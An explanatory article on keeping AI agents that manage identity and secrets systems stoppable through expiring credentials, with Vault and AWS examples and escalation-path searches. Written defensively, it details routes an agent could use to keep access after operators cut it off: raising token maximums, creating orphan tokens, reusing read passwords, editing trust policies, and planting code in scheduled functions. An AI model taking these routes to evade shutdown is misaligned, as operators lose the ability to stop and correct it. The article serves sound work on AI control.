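# AI agents that administer identity, secrets and access infrastructure

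## Expiring credentials and why an agent should not control their renewal

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, sometimes for hours without a person approving each step. Companies have begun to give agents work on the systems that control who can use what on their computers. Microsoft offers agents for Entra, its identity service, that prepare reviews of employees' access, look for gaps in sign-in policies and, in one preview version, create and disable applications. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud provider, has an agent for DevOps, the work of updating software and keeping it running. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) lets that agent change a customer's cloud resources during an incident, with an operator's approval. Engineers who do this work hold some of the most powerful accounts in an organisation, and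 an agent that takes it over needs much the same access.

An agent that administers access infrastructure may make mistakes or follow instructions an attacker planted in its input, so its owners need a way to stop it. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty percent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. In the incidents with agentic systems where a stop was possible but absent, the missing element was mostly technical capacity rather than legal authority. One old and simple technical method is to give the agent credentials that expire, and to stop renewing them when the agent needs to be stopped.

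### The life of a token

A credential is anything a program presents to prove its identity, such as a password, a key or a certificate. Many agents use tokens, which are strings of characters that a service issues after a login and the program attaches to each later request. A token usually has a time to live (TTL), which is how long it works. Renewal extends that period or replaces the token with a new one that gives the same access. Revocation ends a token early.

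HashiCorp's *Introduction to tokens* describes how tokens work in Vault, a product that keeps secrets for other programs. A program logs in with proof of its identity, which Vault checks with a provider it trusts. Vault then returns a token with one or more policies that set what the program may do. In one demonstration, the token lasts one minute and the program can renew it, but only up to two minutes in total, so a late renewal gives it only the 38 seconds that are left. After that, Vault rejects the token and the program has to log in again. An administrator can also revoke the token at any point, for instance if someone accidentally publishes it in source code. Tokens in real use last longer. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says these credentials last from 15 minutes to 36 hours, and Microsoft Entra access tokens last one hour by default.

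Renewal involves the agent, an issuer, a permission policy and a secret store. The agent holds the token and usually requests a new one. The issuer, which creates or signs credentials, grants or refuses the request. A permission policy defines which identity may do what to which resource. It applies both when the issuer decides whether to renew the token and when the agent tries to use the renewed one. The secret store keeps longer-lived credentials, such as the password or key the agent uses to log in once it can no longer renew its token. Vault is both a secret store and an issuer. Entra is an issuer that also holds policies. When an access token expires, the application sends Entra a second credential, called a refresh token, and Entra re-evaluates its policies before issuing new access and refresh tokens.

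According to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*, nobody can revoke temporary credentials once they are issued. But AWS checks the permissions behind them at every request, so an administrator who needs to cut off access quickly can remove those permissions. This makes the credentials useless, usually within a few minutes.

### Stopping an agent by letting its access lapse

In computer science, a lease is a right that expires by itself. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the idea for file servers whose clients keep local copies of files. A client holds a lease on a file for, say, ten seconds, and during that time the server changes the file only with the client's approval. If the server can't reach the client, it waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change, without needing to find out whether the client has crashed or the network is down.

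An operator can likewise cut off an agent by not renewing its credentials, which works even if the agent never receives or obeys a message. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, Deochake (2026) describes a case in which a coding agent sends out 50 sub-agents to patch a company's software, then begins to produce patches with security flaws. The operator terminates the coordinating agent, but the sub-agents keep deploying bad code until their one-hour tokens expire. Deochake proposes shortening this delay by making each sub-agent's access depend on a signed "heartbeat" from its parent. Once the heartbeats stop, every descendant loses access, within 40 seconds at most if the parent sends one every ten seconds.

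Expiry also cuts off an agent's access when nobody acts, provided that someone or something other than the agent must renew the credential. The agent loses access even if its supervisor is asleep or the supervising program has crashed. HashiCorp's *Tokens* describes one such credential, which stays valid as long as a system keeps renewing it and expires soon after the renewals stop. By contrast, the kill switch that the identity company Okta provides for AI agents stops an agent from getting new tokens only after an administrator has manually disabled the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server.

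Joint government guidance from May 2026 recommends short-lived credentials for agents, CyberScoop reported. However, according to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), refreshing tokens that last about five minutes slows agents down. Healthy agents can also lose access in Deochake's design, because a network failure looks the same as a revocation.

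An agent can do harm even in a short window. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, calculates that an agent making 100 calls a second can make about 6,000 unauthorised calls in sixty seconds, a delay that a human administrator would hardly notice. For this reason, the OpenID Foundation's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests credentials that allow a fixed number of operations, an option that Vault already has. This limits the damage when an agent is stopped late, but, as with a TTL, only if the agent cannot extend the limit itself.

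### Renewal separation

Gray and Cheriton could assume that only the server extends a lease. They designed for machines that crash or stop responding, and did not address machines that work against the server. An agent can safely request a renewal, as most client programs do. This becomes unsafe if the agent can also approve the request or get the same access in some other way.

Renewal separation means that no sequence of actions available to an agent can give it working access after the party that renews its credentials has stopped, except through tokens it already holds, which work until they expire. This is a reachability condition on a graph. Each point in the graph is a possible arrangement of accounts, policies, stored secrets and issuer settings, and an arrow leads from one point to another if the agent's permissions let it make that change. Some changes give the agent new permissions,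 which adds arrows. Renewal separation holds if no path, however long, leads to a point where the agent still has access after its last legitimate token has expired.

The path may begin well before anyone decides to stop the agent, for example with an account that the agent created a month earlier. A reviewer therefore has to search for chains of permitted actions, which security engineers call escalation paths, and not just check whether the agent has a permission with "renew" in its name.

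Where the condition holds, it gives a bound:

residual access time ≤ remaining TTL + enforcement delay

Residual access time is how long the agent can still act after someone has decided to stop renewing its credentials. It is the sum of the remaining TTL of the longest-lived credential the agent holds at that moment and the enforcement delay, which is any extra time a credential keeps working after it expires, for example because clocks are out of sync or a service has cached an earlier approval. The enforcement delay can be long. Microsoft warns that some applications issue their own session tokens after a login, that Entra cannot directly revoke these tokens, and that such an application may never send the user back to Entra while its own token is valid. Such a session is best treated as another credential, with its own TTL included in the calculation.

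Suppose an agent receives a one-hour token at 14:00 and its operator decides at 14:20 to stop renewing it. The token expires at 15:00. If the services the agent uses can accept an expired token for up to two minutes, the agent loses access by 15:02, 42 minutes after the decision. If the agent had renewed the token just before 14:20, it could have kept access for up to 62 minutes after the decision. The table shows how many calls an agent could make over the full life of several credentials at Parakhin's rate of 100 calls a second, assuming that services reject each credential as soon as it expires.

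| Credential | Time until access ends, at worst | Calls in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Deochake's design, heartbeat every ten seconds | 40 seconds | 4,000 |
| Five-minute token | 5 minutes | 30,000 |
| Entra access token, default life | 1 hour | 360,000 |
| AWS temporary credential, default life | 12 hours | 4.3 million |

Suppose the same agent can also read, in the secret store, the password of another account that may request tokens. The operator stops renewing at 14:20 as before. At 14:50 the agent logs in with the password and gets a token that works until 15:50, and at 15:40 it logs in again. Each login adds up to an hour, and nothing limits the number of logins, so stopping renewal no longer limits how long the agent keeps access. A TTL of five minutes would not restore the limit, because the agent would only have to log in more often. Closing nine other routes to a new token would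 not restore it either if this one stayed open.

A cap on renewals helps if the agent can neither raise the cap nor start afresh with a new login. The Cloud Security Alliance describes tokens that agents can renew themselves, but only up to a maximum number of times and without gaining permissions. The agent's access still ends, though later than it would without renewals. Deochake's 40-second figure depends on a similar assumption, that the parent's signing key has not been stolen. Anyone who steals the key can forge heartbeats until the services that check them start rejecting it.

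The routes also include work that the agent has left behind. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a shutdown in which the operator receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the token and sees the process exit, but a job the agent had queued still takes effect through a remote worker. In the paper's tests, an action scheduled before the stop still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only retired the agent's authority at its source. It failed in two runs that also put up a barrier at the receiving service. A queued job with a fixed task may do damage one last time, but a job that fetches a fresh token and takes new instructions is itself a renewal route.

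An agent can also gain a way to renew its credentials without anyone changing the credentials themselves. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's reach grows when someone connects a new tool or when an existing tool changes, and recommends fresh approval each time. An organisation that has checked for renewal routes would have to check again after such changes.

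### When access is the agent's work

An organisation can keep most agents away from the system that renews their credentials, because an agent that writes reports or fixes web pages does not need it. Even a fairly powerful agent can work without it. The policy that AWS wrote for its DevOps agent, for example, allows almost every action in a customer's account but excludes the services for identities, permissions and tokens, apart from a few read-only operations. This blocks the most direct routes to renewal, but the separation is incomplete because the agent can still use AWS's secret store and computing services, where it may find other identities' credentials.

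*Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) requires that shutdown controls be protected from modification by the agents under test. The rule makes sense for agents in general, but it is hard to apply to an agent that administers access. Such an agent's shutdown controls consist of accounts, policies and tokens, which are what it is there to change, though how much it can change depends on the job.

An agent that rotates secrets replaces passwords and keys on a schedule, or after a leak, so that stolen copies soon stop working. For each secret, it creates a new credential in the system that will accept it, such as a database, puts the new value in the secret store for the programs that need it, and disables the old one. It therefore needs write access to the store and permission to create credentials for identities other than its own. The agent also sees every secret it rotates, unless the store or the database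 generates the new value without revealing it to the agent.

**Repairing permissions during an outage.** A service goes down because a faulty change has removed its permission to read a database. To correct the faulty policy, the agent needs write access to the policies of other identities. Administrators use the same kind of access to cut off an identity. AWS tells them to edit the role's policy so that it denies every action, which also blocks credentials issued earlier. If the agent can edit its own role's policy, it could remove the denial, provided that it acts in the few minutes before the change takes effect or holds a second identity that still works.

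**Revoking compromised accounts.** When a security operations agent sees signs that someone has stolen an account, it shuts the account down. In Entra, this means disabling the account, revoking its refresh tokens and disabling the user's devices. Microsoft requires the User Administrator role to disable an ordinary account and the stronger Privileged Authentication Administrator role to disable an administrator's. *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens*, guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in most cases calls for the broader Global Administrator permissions, so that the revocation covers every role. Disabling an account sets one field in its record to "false", and an agent with general write access to user records can set the field back to "true". Such an agent could also disable the accounts of the people who would otherwise stop it.

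## Write access to a secret store

An agent that rotates passwords or sets up new applications has to write to the organisation's secret store. In HashiCorp Vault, write access can mean very different things, because everything has a path, much like a file on a disk. According to HashiCorp's *Policies*, these paths cover stored secrets, login methods and Vault's own configuration. A policy lists the paths a token may use and the operations it may perform on each, such as create, read, update and delete. Some sensitive paths also require a capability called sudo. In a policy file, a line that lets an agent change how long tokens last looks much like one that lets it change a database password.

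### How Vault limits a token's life

Renewing a Vault token extends its TTL, but normally only up to a maximum that Vault counts from the token's creation. HashiCorp describes three settings that determine this maximum. The system maximum is 32 days unless an administrator changes it in Vault's configuration file. An administrator can also set a maximum on a mount, which is the path where a login method or a store of secrets is attached, and this overrides the system maximum whether it is longer or shorter. Finally, the login method that issued the token can supply its own value for a role, a group or a user. That value can be shorter than the mount's maximum but not longer. In the usual case, then:

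maximum life = the smaller of the login method's value and the mount's maximum

latest expiry = time of creation + maximum life

If the mount has no maximum, the system maximum applies. Vault recalculates the token's maximum at every renewal, using the current settings.

Suppose an agent logs in to Vault at 09:00 on Monday and gets a one-hour token, which it renews whenever the token is about to expire. The mount's maximum token lifetime is 24 hours, and the login method sets no maximum of its own. A renewal at 08:30 on Tuesday therefore extends the token only until 09:00, when it stops working. But suppose the agent can also edit the mount's settings and raises the maximum to 120 days on Monday evening. The change affects the token at its next renewal. Vault then counts 120 days from Monday morning, so the agent can keep renewing its one-hour token for almost four months.

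HashiCorp's *Tune the lease time-to-live (TTL)* demonstrates the effect with the same figure. An administrator creates a login role with a 120-day maximum, but its tokens last only 32 days because the mount's maximum is lower. Once the administrator raises the mount's maximum, the same login produces a 120-day token. In an example in HashiCorp's *Token TTLs Overview and Relationships*, raising only the mount's default TTL, to 60 days, still gives a 32-day token because the maximum has not changed. If the login role in the Monday example had its own 24-hour maximum, the agent would have to raise that as well.

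It also matters who does the renewing. Vault attaches a default policy to every token unless someone excludes it, and this policy lets a token renew itself. If the operator in the example decides at 14:20 on Monday to let the agent's access lapse, the result depends on what the agent can do:

| What the agent can do | Access ends at the latest |
|---|---|
| Use its token but not renew it | Monday 15:20 |
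| Renew the token, but not edit the settings | Tuesday 09:00 |
| Renew the token and raise the mount's maximum to 120 days | Almost 120 days later |

With self-renewal, residual access can last until the maximum is reached, rather than only until the current TTL expires. This raises the limit from one hour to as much as 18 hours and 40 minutes. If the agent can also edit the maximum, it can keep raising it, so residual access has no fixed limit.

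An operator can use the same mechanism against the agent by lowering the maximum below the token's current age. The token then cannot be extended, but it keeps working until its current TTL runs out. This works only if the agent cannot raise the maximum again before then.

An agent could extend the time limit on its own access without intending to escape control. HashiCorp notes that existing applications may be unable to handle short-lived credentials and that administrators can adjust the TTLs on each mount. An agent investigating why a nightly job keeps losing access might reasonably lengthen the TTL. If the agent's login method uses the same mount, the change would also extend its own access.

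### Tokens that end and tokens that need not

An explicit maximum TTL prevents this for a particular token, because Vault records the limit on the token itself and later changes to the system, mount or role settings do not affect it. *How to set up a periodic token with unlimited renewal*, a thread on HashiCorp's forum, quotes documentation that describes the limit as "a hard cap" even where the other settings would allow a renewal.

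An agent may be able to log in again and get a second token with the same permissions, while the first one keeps working. Logging in again is becoming easier for agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, reports that Vault 1.21 accepts identity documents in SPIFFE format, a standard for identifying programs. An agent can exchange such a document for a Vault token without keeping a separate password. This leaves one less secret to steal, but anyone who wants to stop the agent must also stop it from getting new identity documents.

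Vault's periodic tokens have no maximum lifetime and stay valid for as long as a system keeps renewing them. Each renewal resets the TTL to a fixed period, such as 24 hours. HashiCorp intends them for services that cannot easily replace a token, such as those with long-lived database connections. If an agent can renew its own periodic token, it can keep its access indefinitely. If only a separate supervisor can renew the token, the agent's access ends within one period of the last renewal.

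Vault's token accessors suit this arrangement. Vault creates an accessor, which is a reference number, with each token. According to HashiCorp, the accessor can be used to look up the token's details, renew it or revoke it, but not to log in to Vault or read secrets. A supervisor with permission to renew tokens could hold the accessor while the agent holds the token. To prevent the agent from renewing its own token, the administrator would have to leave the default policy off the token or remove self-renewal from that policy. The administrator could also set an explicit maximum lifetime as an additional safeguard.

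An agent may also be able to create tokens. A token it creates with its own token is normally a child of that token. When Vault revokes a parent token, it also revokes the children and any credentials issued to them. HashiCorp says this is so that a user "cannot escape revocation by simply generating a never-ending tree of child ...". Children also expire with their parent. In HashiCorp's example, a token with one hour left has descendants with two, three and four hours left, and all of them stop working after that hour.

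An orphan token has no parent, so it survives when the token used to create it is revoked. In HashiCorp's tutorial, an administrator uses one token to create a child token and an orphan, then revokes the original. Vault rejects the child but still accepts the orphan. An agent that can create orphans could use each one to create the next before it expires, and so keep access indefinitely. Vault therefore restricts most ways of creating them. Creating one directly requires sudo or write access to a dedicated path. An administrator can also define a token role, a template for new tokens, that produces orphans. But logging in through any ordinary login method also produces an orphan, and requires only a valid credential.

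A related operation revokes a token but turns its immediate children into orphans. HashiCorp reserves it for tokens with sudo and urges caution. An agent with this permission could orphan a token so that it still works after the agent's operator revokes the tree it came from.

| Token | When it stops working | Does it keep renewal separation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary renewable token | At the maximum in force when the agent last renews it | Only if the agent cannot change the settings |
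| Token with an explicit maximum | By a time fixed at creation | Yes, for that token |
| Batch token, a lightweight type that nobody can renew | After a fixed TTL | Yes, for that token |
| Periodic token that the agent renews | When the agent stops renewing it | No, unless it has an explicit maximum |
| Periodic token that only a supervisor renews | Within one period of the last renewal | Yes |
| Child token | With its parent, or earlier | Yes, if the parent's access ends |
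| Orphan token | At its own expiry | No, if the agent can keep creating them |

Root tokens can do anything in Vault and are the only tokens that can last forever without renewal. An agent that holds a root token can undo every limit in the table. Creating a root token without an existing one requires the consent of several key holders.

### What an agent can do with a secret

Reading a secret can be enough to break renewal separation if the secret is a password that lets the agent log in as another account. In Vault, that login creates an orphan token, so revoking the agent's original token does not revoke the new one. The agent can also keep a copy of the password, which works until someone changes it in the system that accepts it.

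Agents can acquire such copies by accident. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen and Zhang (2026) examined 17,022 skills (add-on packages for agents) from a marketplace of 170,226. Debug logging accounted for 73.5 percent of the vulnerabilities they found. A developer has a program print a credential while testing, and the agent's software passes everything the program prints to the language model. If the agent's assigned token stops working, the agent might then use a password in its context simply because the password still works.

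Vault can also generate credentials on request, such as a temporary database login. HashiCorp classes this request as a read because it only fetches data, so an agent with a read-only policy may be able to create new logins. These credentials are less of a problem for renewal separation than stored passwords, since Vault ties each one to the token that requested it and revokes them together. However, in *Default policy has sys/leases/renew*, a HashiCorp forum user points out that the default policy lets a token renew any such credential, including another identity's, given its lease ID. An agent that finds the ID in a log could keep another identity's temporary login alive for longer than its administrator expects, though the user also wondered how an attacker would obtain the ID.

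Rotation becomes self-renewal when the agent rotates the credential it logs in with. An operator on the same forum proposed nearly the same arrangement for applications in *App Role "self renewal"*. The applications logged in through AppRole, a Vault login method for programs, with secrets that never expired. The operator wanted the secrets to expire and each application to write its own replacement in time, and asked whether an application with that permission could also change its other settings. The change would be an improvement for an ordinary application, but it breaks renewal separation for an agent that someone may need to stop. Even if the permission covers nothing else, the agent can replace its login secret before each expiry, so its access never lapses by itself.

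Rotating other identities' credentials is also risky if the agent chooses or sees the new values. Vault can restrict which fields a token may change. One of HashiCorp's sample policies lets its holder set the password of any user under a particular login method, but not the TTL of that user's tokens. An agent with this policy could still set another user's password and log in as that user.

Changing who may read a secret means editing a policy. Vault fixes a token's list of policies when it issues the token, but it checks the current contents of those policies on every request. An agent that can edit one of its own policies can therefore give itself new permissions that apply from its next request, without a new token. It could give itself access to a stored password, or to the settings for its own maximum TTL. As in AWS, an operator can also cut off a token by removing the permissions behind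 it, though an agent with a second token might be able to restore them.

The permission to change how long credentials last is easy to grant by mistake. According to HashiCorp's */sys/auth*, the reference page for login methods, Vault requires sudo to change a login method's maximum TTL through the dedicated path, but not through the general path for mounts. A reviewer who looks only for sudo in an agent's policy could therefore miss this permission. In a passage on replicated Vault systems, the page also warns against letting untrusted administrators assign policies or configure login methods.

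### The Vault MCP server

Agents can do some of this work through HashiCorp's official Vault MCP server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets language models use outside tools, and the server makes Vault operations available as tools. HashiCorp's *MCP server tools* lists sixteen. Four list, create, read and delete secrets. Nine handle certificates, including one that issues them and one that creates a certificate authority. The other three list, create and delete mounts. None of the sixteen renews a token, edits a policy or changes a mount's maximum TTL.

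The tools can still make substantial changes, and write operations are on by default. HashiCorp's *Connect AI agents to Vault using the MCP server*, a tutorial tested in May 2026, describes a setting that makes the server read-only. This prevents an agent from deleting secrets or mounts through the server, but not from reading a secret, which may be all it needs to log in as someone else.

In the tutorial, an operations engineer gives GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, access to a test installation of Vault. The engineer writes a policy for the assistant and creates a token with an eight-hour TTL. The policy allows the following:

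- creating, reading, changing and deleting every secret on the mount named "secret"
- reading the list of mounts
- creating, changing and deleting one certificate mount, including its TTL settings
- configuring the certificate authority on that mount and signing certificates with it

The policy blocks some renewal routes because it doesn't let the agent edit policies, create tokens or change the settings of any login method. The agent can change the certificate mount's TTL settings, but these affect what the mount issues, not the agent's own token.

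The token has an eight-hour TTL, but its holder can extend that to as long as 32 days under Vault's standard settings, because the token is renewable, carries the default policy and has no explicit maximum TTL. The MCP server has no tool for renewing it, but the tutorial puts the token in the code editor's environment, where an agent that can run commands may be able to read it and contact Vault directly. The tutorial also starts the editor from the engineer's terminal, which holds a root token for the test installation, so the editor would normally inherit that token too. If the agent can read the root token, the sample policy does not limit what the agent can do.

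HashiCorp recommends a new token for each working session and provides a script that revokes the agent's token when the user closes the editor. If the script works, the agent loses access through that token well before the 32 days are up. Without the script, the user has to revoke the token by hand.

The larger problem is that the agent can access every secret on the mount. The tutorial's mount starts empty, so there is nothing to misuse at first, but a company's mount might hold the login secrets of build systems, backup jobs or administrators. The agent could regain access with any of these secrets that can be used to obtain a new token. HashiCorp warns that this permission is broad and tells readers to limit it to one application's secrets in production. That would be a large improvement, but the policy would preserve renewal separation only if none of those secrets could be used to log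 in to Vault or to another system the agent should lose access to. Certificate signing raises a similar question wherever a service accepts the agent's certificates as proof of identity.

HashiCorp also advises that in production "a separate privileged token should enable mounts", rather than the agent's token. It would make sense for that separate token to control the TTL settings too, which the sample policy leaves to the agent. When creating the agent's token, an administrator could also set an explicit maximum TTL of eight hours and leave out the default policy, both of which Vault supports. These changes would limit the agent's token to eight hours, but the agent could still use other credentials it had read.

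HashiCorp's *Security model for Vault MCP server* focuses on false model output, malicious instructions in prompts and tools that attackers have altered or replaced. It excludes concerns about the underlying model, which is normal for the maker of a connector. This appears to leave out a model that tries to keep its own access, so the organisation has to plan for that case itself.

### Credentials that the model never sees

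An agent that never sees a password cannot copy it, log it or use it elsewhere. Several systems therefore put a broker, a trusted program that holds the credentials, between the agent and the services it uses. The agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the credential and forwards the request. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that gives an agent permission for narrowly defined web requests and remote commands instead of a key, along with a plan for evaluating the prototype.

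In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a broker already in use. They work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker. It is separate from HashiCorp Vault. Corvic's product stores each credential in a record called a connector, which also specifies the service the credential is for. Code that the agent runs receives only the connector's name.

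The researchers ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service. They looked for the credential from inside the environment where the agent's code runs, checking environment variables, twelve common file locations and the requests the code prepared. They also contacted three websites that repeat back whatever they receive, to see whether the broker would send the credential to the wrong place. A successful request to GitHub that needed a login showed that the broker was working.

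All 16 probes, across seven types of control, gave the expected result. The credential did not appear anywhere the researchers checked, and the broker did not send it to the unrelated services they tried. The sample is small, and the researchers did not test redirects or a destination under an attacker's control. The results support the limited conclusion that an agent can use this broker for ordinary work without the credential appearing in any of the obvious places.

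Hiding a secret's value from the agent did much more to prevent exposure than to limit what the agent could do with the secret. The researchers used their own judgement to score eight threats by likelihood and impact, on a scale up to 25, before and after adding the broker. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connector with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. They point out that a credential with write access to a service still has that access when a broker sends it.

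A broker can make an agent easier to stop. Because the agent has no copy of the credential, an operator can block its next request by disabling the connector, without waiting for a token to expire. This works only if the operator controls the broker. An agent can act through a credential it has never seen, so withholding the credential does not by itself provide renewal separation, which concerns whether the agent can still act.

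An agent that administers the broker may be able to re-enable a connector that the operator has disabled. It could also connect itself to a credential meant for another program. If it can change the service address in a connector, it may be able to have the broker send the credential to a place where the agent can read it. The experiments do not rule out any of this, because Kenney and colleagues tested an agent that used connectors and did not verify the controls on who may administer them.

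One of their results shows how an agent might come to have that access. The FRED connector failed because its record specified that the key go in a request header, while FRED expects it in the web address. No credential leaked, but someone had to correct the record. Such fixes are ordinary work for a DevOps agent, and general permission to edit connector records could also let it change where a credential is sent and whether a connector is active.

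## Write access to permission policies

Agents repair permissions during outages, draft policies for new software and tighten old ones. *When Your CI/CD Pipeline Becomes an Agent* warns that such an agent may see a program list its storage buckets once, in a debugging script, and grant that permission across the whole organisation. Policies determine who can obtain credentials, so write access to a policy can be dangerous even though the policy, unlike a secret store, contains none. An agent that can change policies may get a new token through an identity that its own policy never mentions.

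### How AWS decides a request

Much of the published research on escalation paths concerns AWS. According to AWS's *Policy evaluation logic*, its identity and access management (IAM) system handles a request by authenticating the caller, working out which policies apply and then evaluating them.

The default answer is no, except for the account's root user. A request succeeds only if some policy allows it, and a single statement that denies it overrides any number that allow it. AWS (2025) describes the order of evaluation. The system first looks for a denial in every policy that applies. It then goes through organisation-wide policies, policies on the resource, policies on the identity, the permissions boundary (a ceiling on what the identity can do) and any policy that restricts the current session. In most cases:

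request allowed = nothing denies it, and the identity's or the resource's policy allows it, and every ceiling permits it

Many AWS identities are roles, which people, programs and cloud services assume to get temporary credentials. Each role has a trust policy that lists who may assume it. For most resources, permission in either the identity's policy or the resource's policy is enough, but a role's trust policy must itself allow the caller. Whoever can edit the trust policy therefore controls who can assume the role.

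When an operator needs to cut off an agent, adding a policy statement that denies every action is safer than deleting the agent's permissions. The policy on a resource, such as a storage bucket, can grant access directly to a user or a particular role session, and within one account that grant works even if the caller's own policy allows nothing. An agent that had added itself to a bucket's policy could therefore keep using the bucket after an operator emptied the agent's own policy, for as long as it held a valid token. A statement denying every action would override the bucket's grant and stop the agent.

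### Five routes from a policy to a credential

Researchers sort escalation paths in different ways. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025), which announced a public catalogue of AWS paths, groups them by what an attacker does to reach another identity. *TAC* (Hu and Khurshid, 2023) groups them by how permissions spread. Cloudsplaining's *Privilege Escalation Findings*, the documentation for a scanning tool, puts edits to trust policies in their own category. For an agent that someone may need to stop, the most important factors are what the agent changes and whether the result remains after its token stops working.

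The most direct route is for the agent to edit its own policy, as in Vault. This becomes renewal once the agent uses its new permissions to obtain another credential or remove an operator's denial. An agent that can write anything into its own policy can also take every other route.

An agent that can edit a role's trust policy can add an identity it controls to the list of those who may assume the role. That identity might belong to another account, which the operator does not control. The role's own permissions stay the same, so a reviewer who checks only what each role may do will see no change.

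The agent could also create a new user, or a new key for an existing one. Hu and Khurshid call the latter credential takeover, a term they also use for password resets. AWS access keys for users don't expire, so if the agent creates one, the remaining TTL in the formula for residual access time becomes infinite, however short-lived the agent's original token was.

A less obvious way for an agent to gain a role's permissions is to launch a virtual machine with that role. AWS lets an identity with the PassRole permission assign a role to a cloud service, such as a new virtual machine. According to Datadog Security Labs, the agent needs an existing role that machines may use, PassRole for that role, and permission to launch machines. It can then run commands on the machine and use the role's credentials, which AWS keeps renewing while the machine runs. A platform engineering agent may well need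 both permissions, because launching machines with roles is an ordinary way to deploy software.

Finally, the agent may change code that already runs under a powerful role, without changing any policy. Datadog Security Labs uses Lambda, AWS's service for running small functions, to show that permission to edit the code is not enough. There must be a function whose role has useful permissions, and something must run the function. An agent without permission to run it can still succeed if the function runs on a schedule.

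| What the agent changes | What can outlast its token | What ends that access |
|---|---|---|
| Its own policy | Nothing, until it obtains another credential | Expiry, or a denial it cannot remove |
| A role's trust policy | The role, for any identity the agent added | Correcting the trust policy and ending open sessions |
| The list of users and keys | A key with no expiry date | Disabling the key |
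| The role on a machine it controls | The machine's supply of new credentials | Shutting down the machine, then waiting for its last credentials to expire |
| Code that runs under a role | The code, whenever something triggers it | Restoring the code and ending open sessions |

Most of the possible ways to gain permissions do not involve editing a policy directly. Hu and Khurshid manually reviewed more than 14,000 AWS operations and extracted 219 templates, each describing how one type of identity or service can pass permissions to another. Only 15 are direct requests to the access system. In 149, the caller has another service make the change. For instance, someone who can update a CloudFormation stack, a set of resources that AWS builds from a configuration file, may be able to give a function a different role. Another 42 involve running code.

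### Searching for a path

A reviewer can look for these chains systematically:

1. Start a set that contains only the agent's identity.
2. For each identity in the set, add every other identity that it can assume, edit or run code as.
3. Repeat step 2 until a full pass adds nothing.
4. Check whether the set contains anything that can renew or issue the agent's credentials. If it does, renewal separation fails.

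In symbols, with *S*ₖ for the set after *k* passes:

*S*₀ = {agent}

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ∪ {*j* : some *i* in *S*ₖ can assume, edit or run code as *j*}

Every pass except the last adds at least one identity, so a system with *n* identities needs at most *n* passes. Hu and Khurshid's detection tool uses a similar procedure. It copies permissions along every open connection between identities until nothing changes, then finds which further connections those permissions could open.

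To be safe, the search should assume that permission to edit an identity lets the agent act as that identity, even though it does not always. The search should also ignore any denial that the agent could remove. It needs a stand-in for identities that do not exist yet, with every permission the agent could give to something it creates. Otherwise the search would miss the new user with the permanent key.

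Suppose a company has five identities:

| Identity | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Agent | Change the code of a nightly reporting function, which runs as Report |
| Report | Assume Deploy |
| Deploy | Edit Issuer's trust policy |
| Issuer | Issue the agent's tokens |
| Admin | Edit every policy, though only staff can sign in as Admin |

The set starts as {Agent}. The first pass adds Report, because the agent can run code as Report by changing the function. The second pass adds Deploy, because Report can assume Deploy. The third adds Issuer, because Deploy can put itself on the list of identities that may assume Issuer. The fourth adds nothing, so the search ends with {Agent, Report, Deploy, Issuer}. Renewal separation fails because Issuer can issue the agent's tokens.

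Admin is the most powerful of the five and can edit the other four, but it is not in the set because none of them can edit it or act as it. The agent's own policy contains a single permission, to update one function, and does not refer to tokens, roles or trust policies.

The company could break the chain by removing Report's permission to assume Deploy. A new search would then end with {Agent, Report}, and the agent could no longer reach the issuer. But code that the agent had put into the function would still run as Report every night after the agent's token expired, and if that code fetched new instructions from outside, the agent would keep Report's access. Step 4 is therefore only a minimum, and the operator also has to check, for every identity left in the set, whether stopping the agent would end its access through that identity. Here the operator would have to either suspend Report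 along with the agent, or restore the function's code and end its open sessions.

Chains of this sort have caused serious damage without any AI agent being involved. In the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which Hu and Khurshid use as their running example, the attacker controlled a machine whose role could assume a second role that could read stored files. The breach exposed the records of more than 100 million customers. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* describes practice environments for similar problems, including two-step paths and paths from a development account to a production account.

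### Whether a program can always find the answer

The search above works on a fixed list of ways to gain access. Computer scientists asked in the 1970s whether a program could answer the question for any permission system at all. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described such a system as a matrix, with a row for each subject (a user or program) and a column for each object (a file, or another subject). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. In one of their examples, Sam creates two files, then lets Joe run one and read the other:

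| | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sam | own | own |
| Joe | execute | read |

The matrix changes only through commands. A command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, runs a fixed series of basic operations. Each operation enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a subject or object. Sam's command, for instance, checks that Sam owns the file and then enters "read" in Joe's cell. A right leaks if some sequence of commands puts it in a cell that did not contain it before.

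Leaks are not necessarily bad, since systems exist partly so that people can share things. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest deleting the trusted subjects from the access matrix before asking whether a right can leak. For an agent, this means leaving out the supervisor that normally renews its token. Otherwise the answer would always be yes, because the supervisor can give the agent a new token.

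Their main theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every system and every starting matrix, whether a given right can leak. The proof uses the Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a table of rules. Alan Turing had shown that no algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever stop. Harrison and colleagues built a permission system that imitates any Turing machine:

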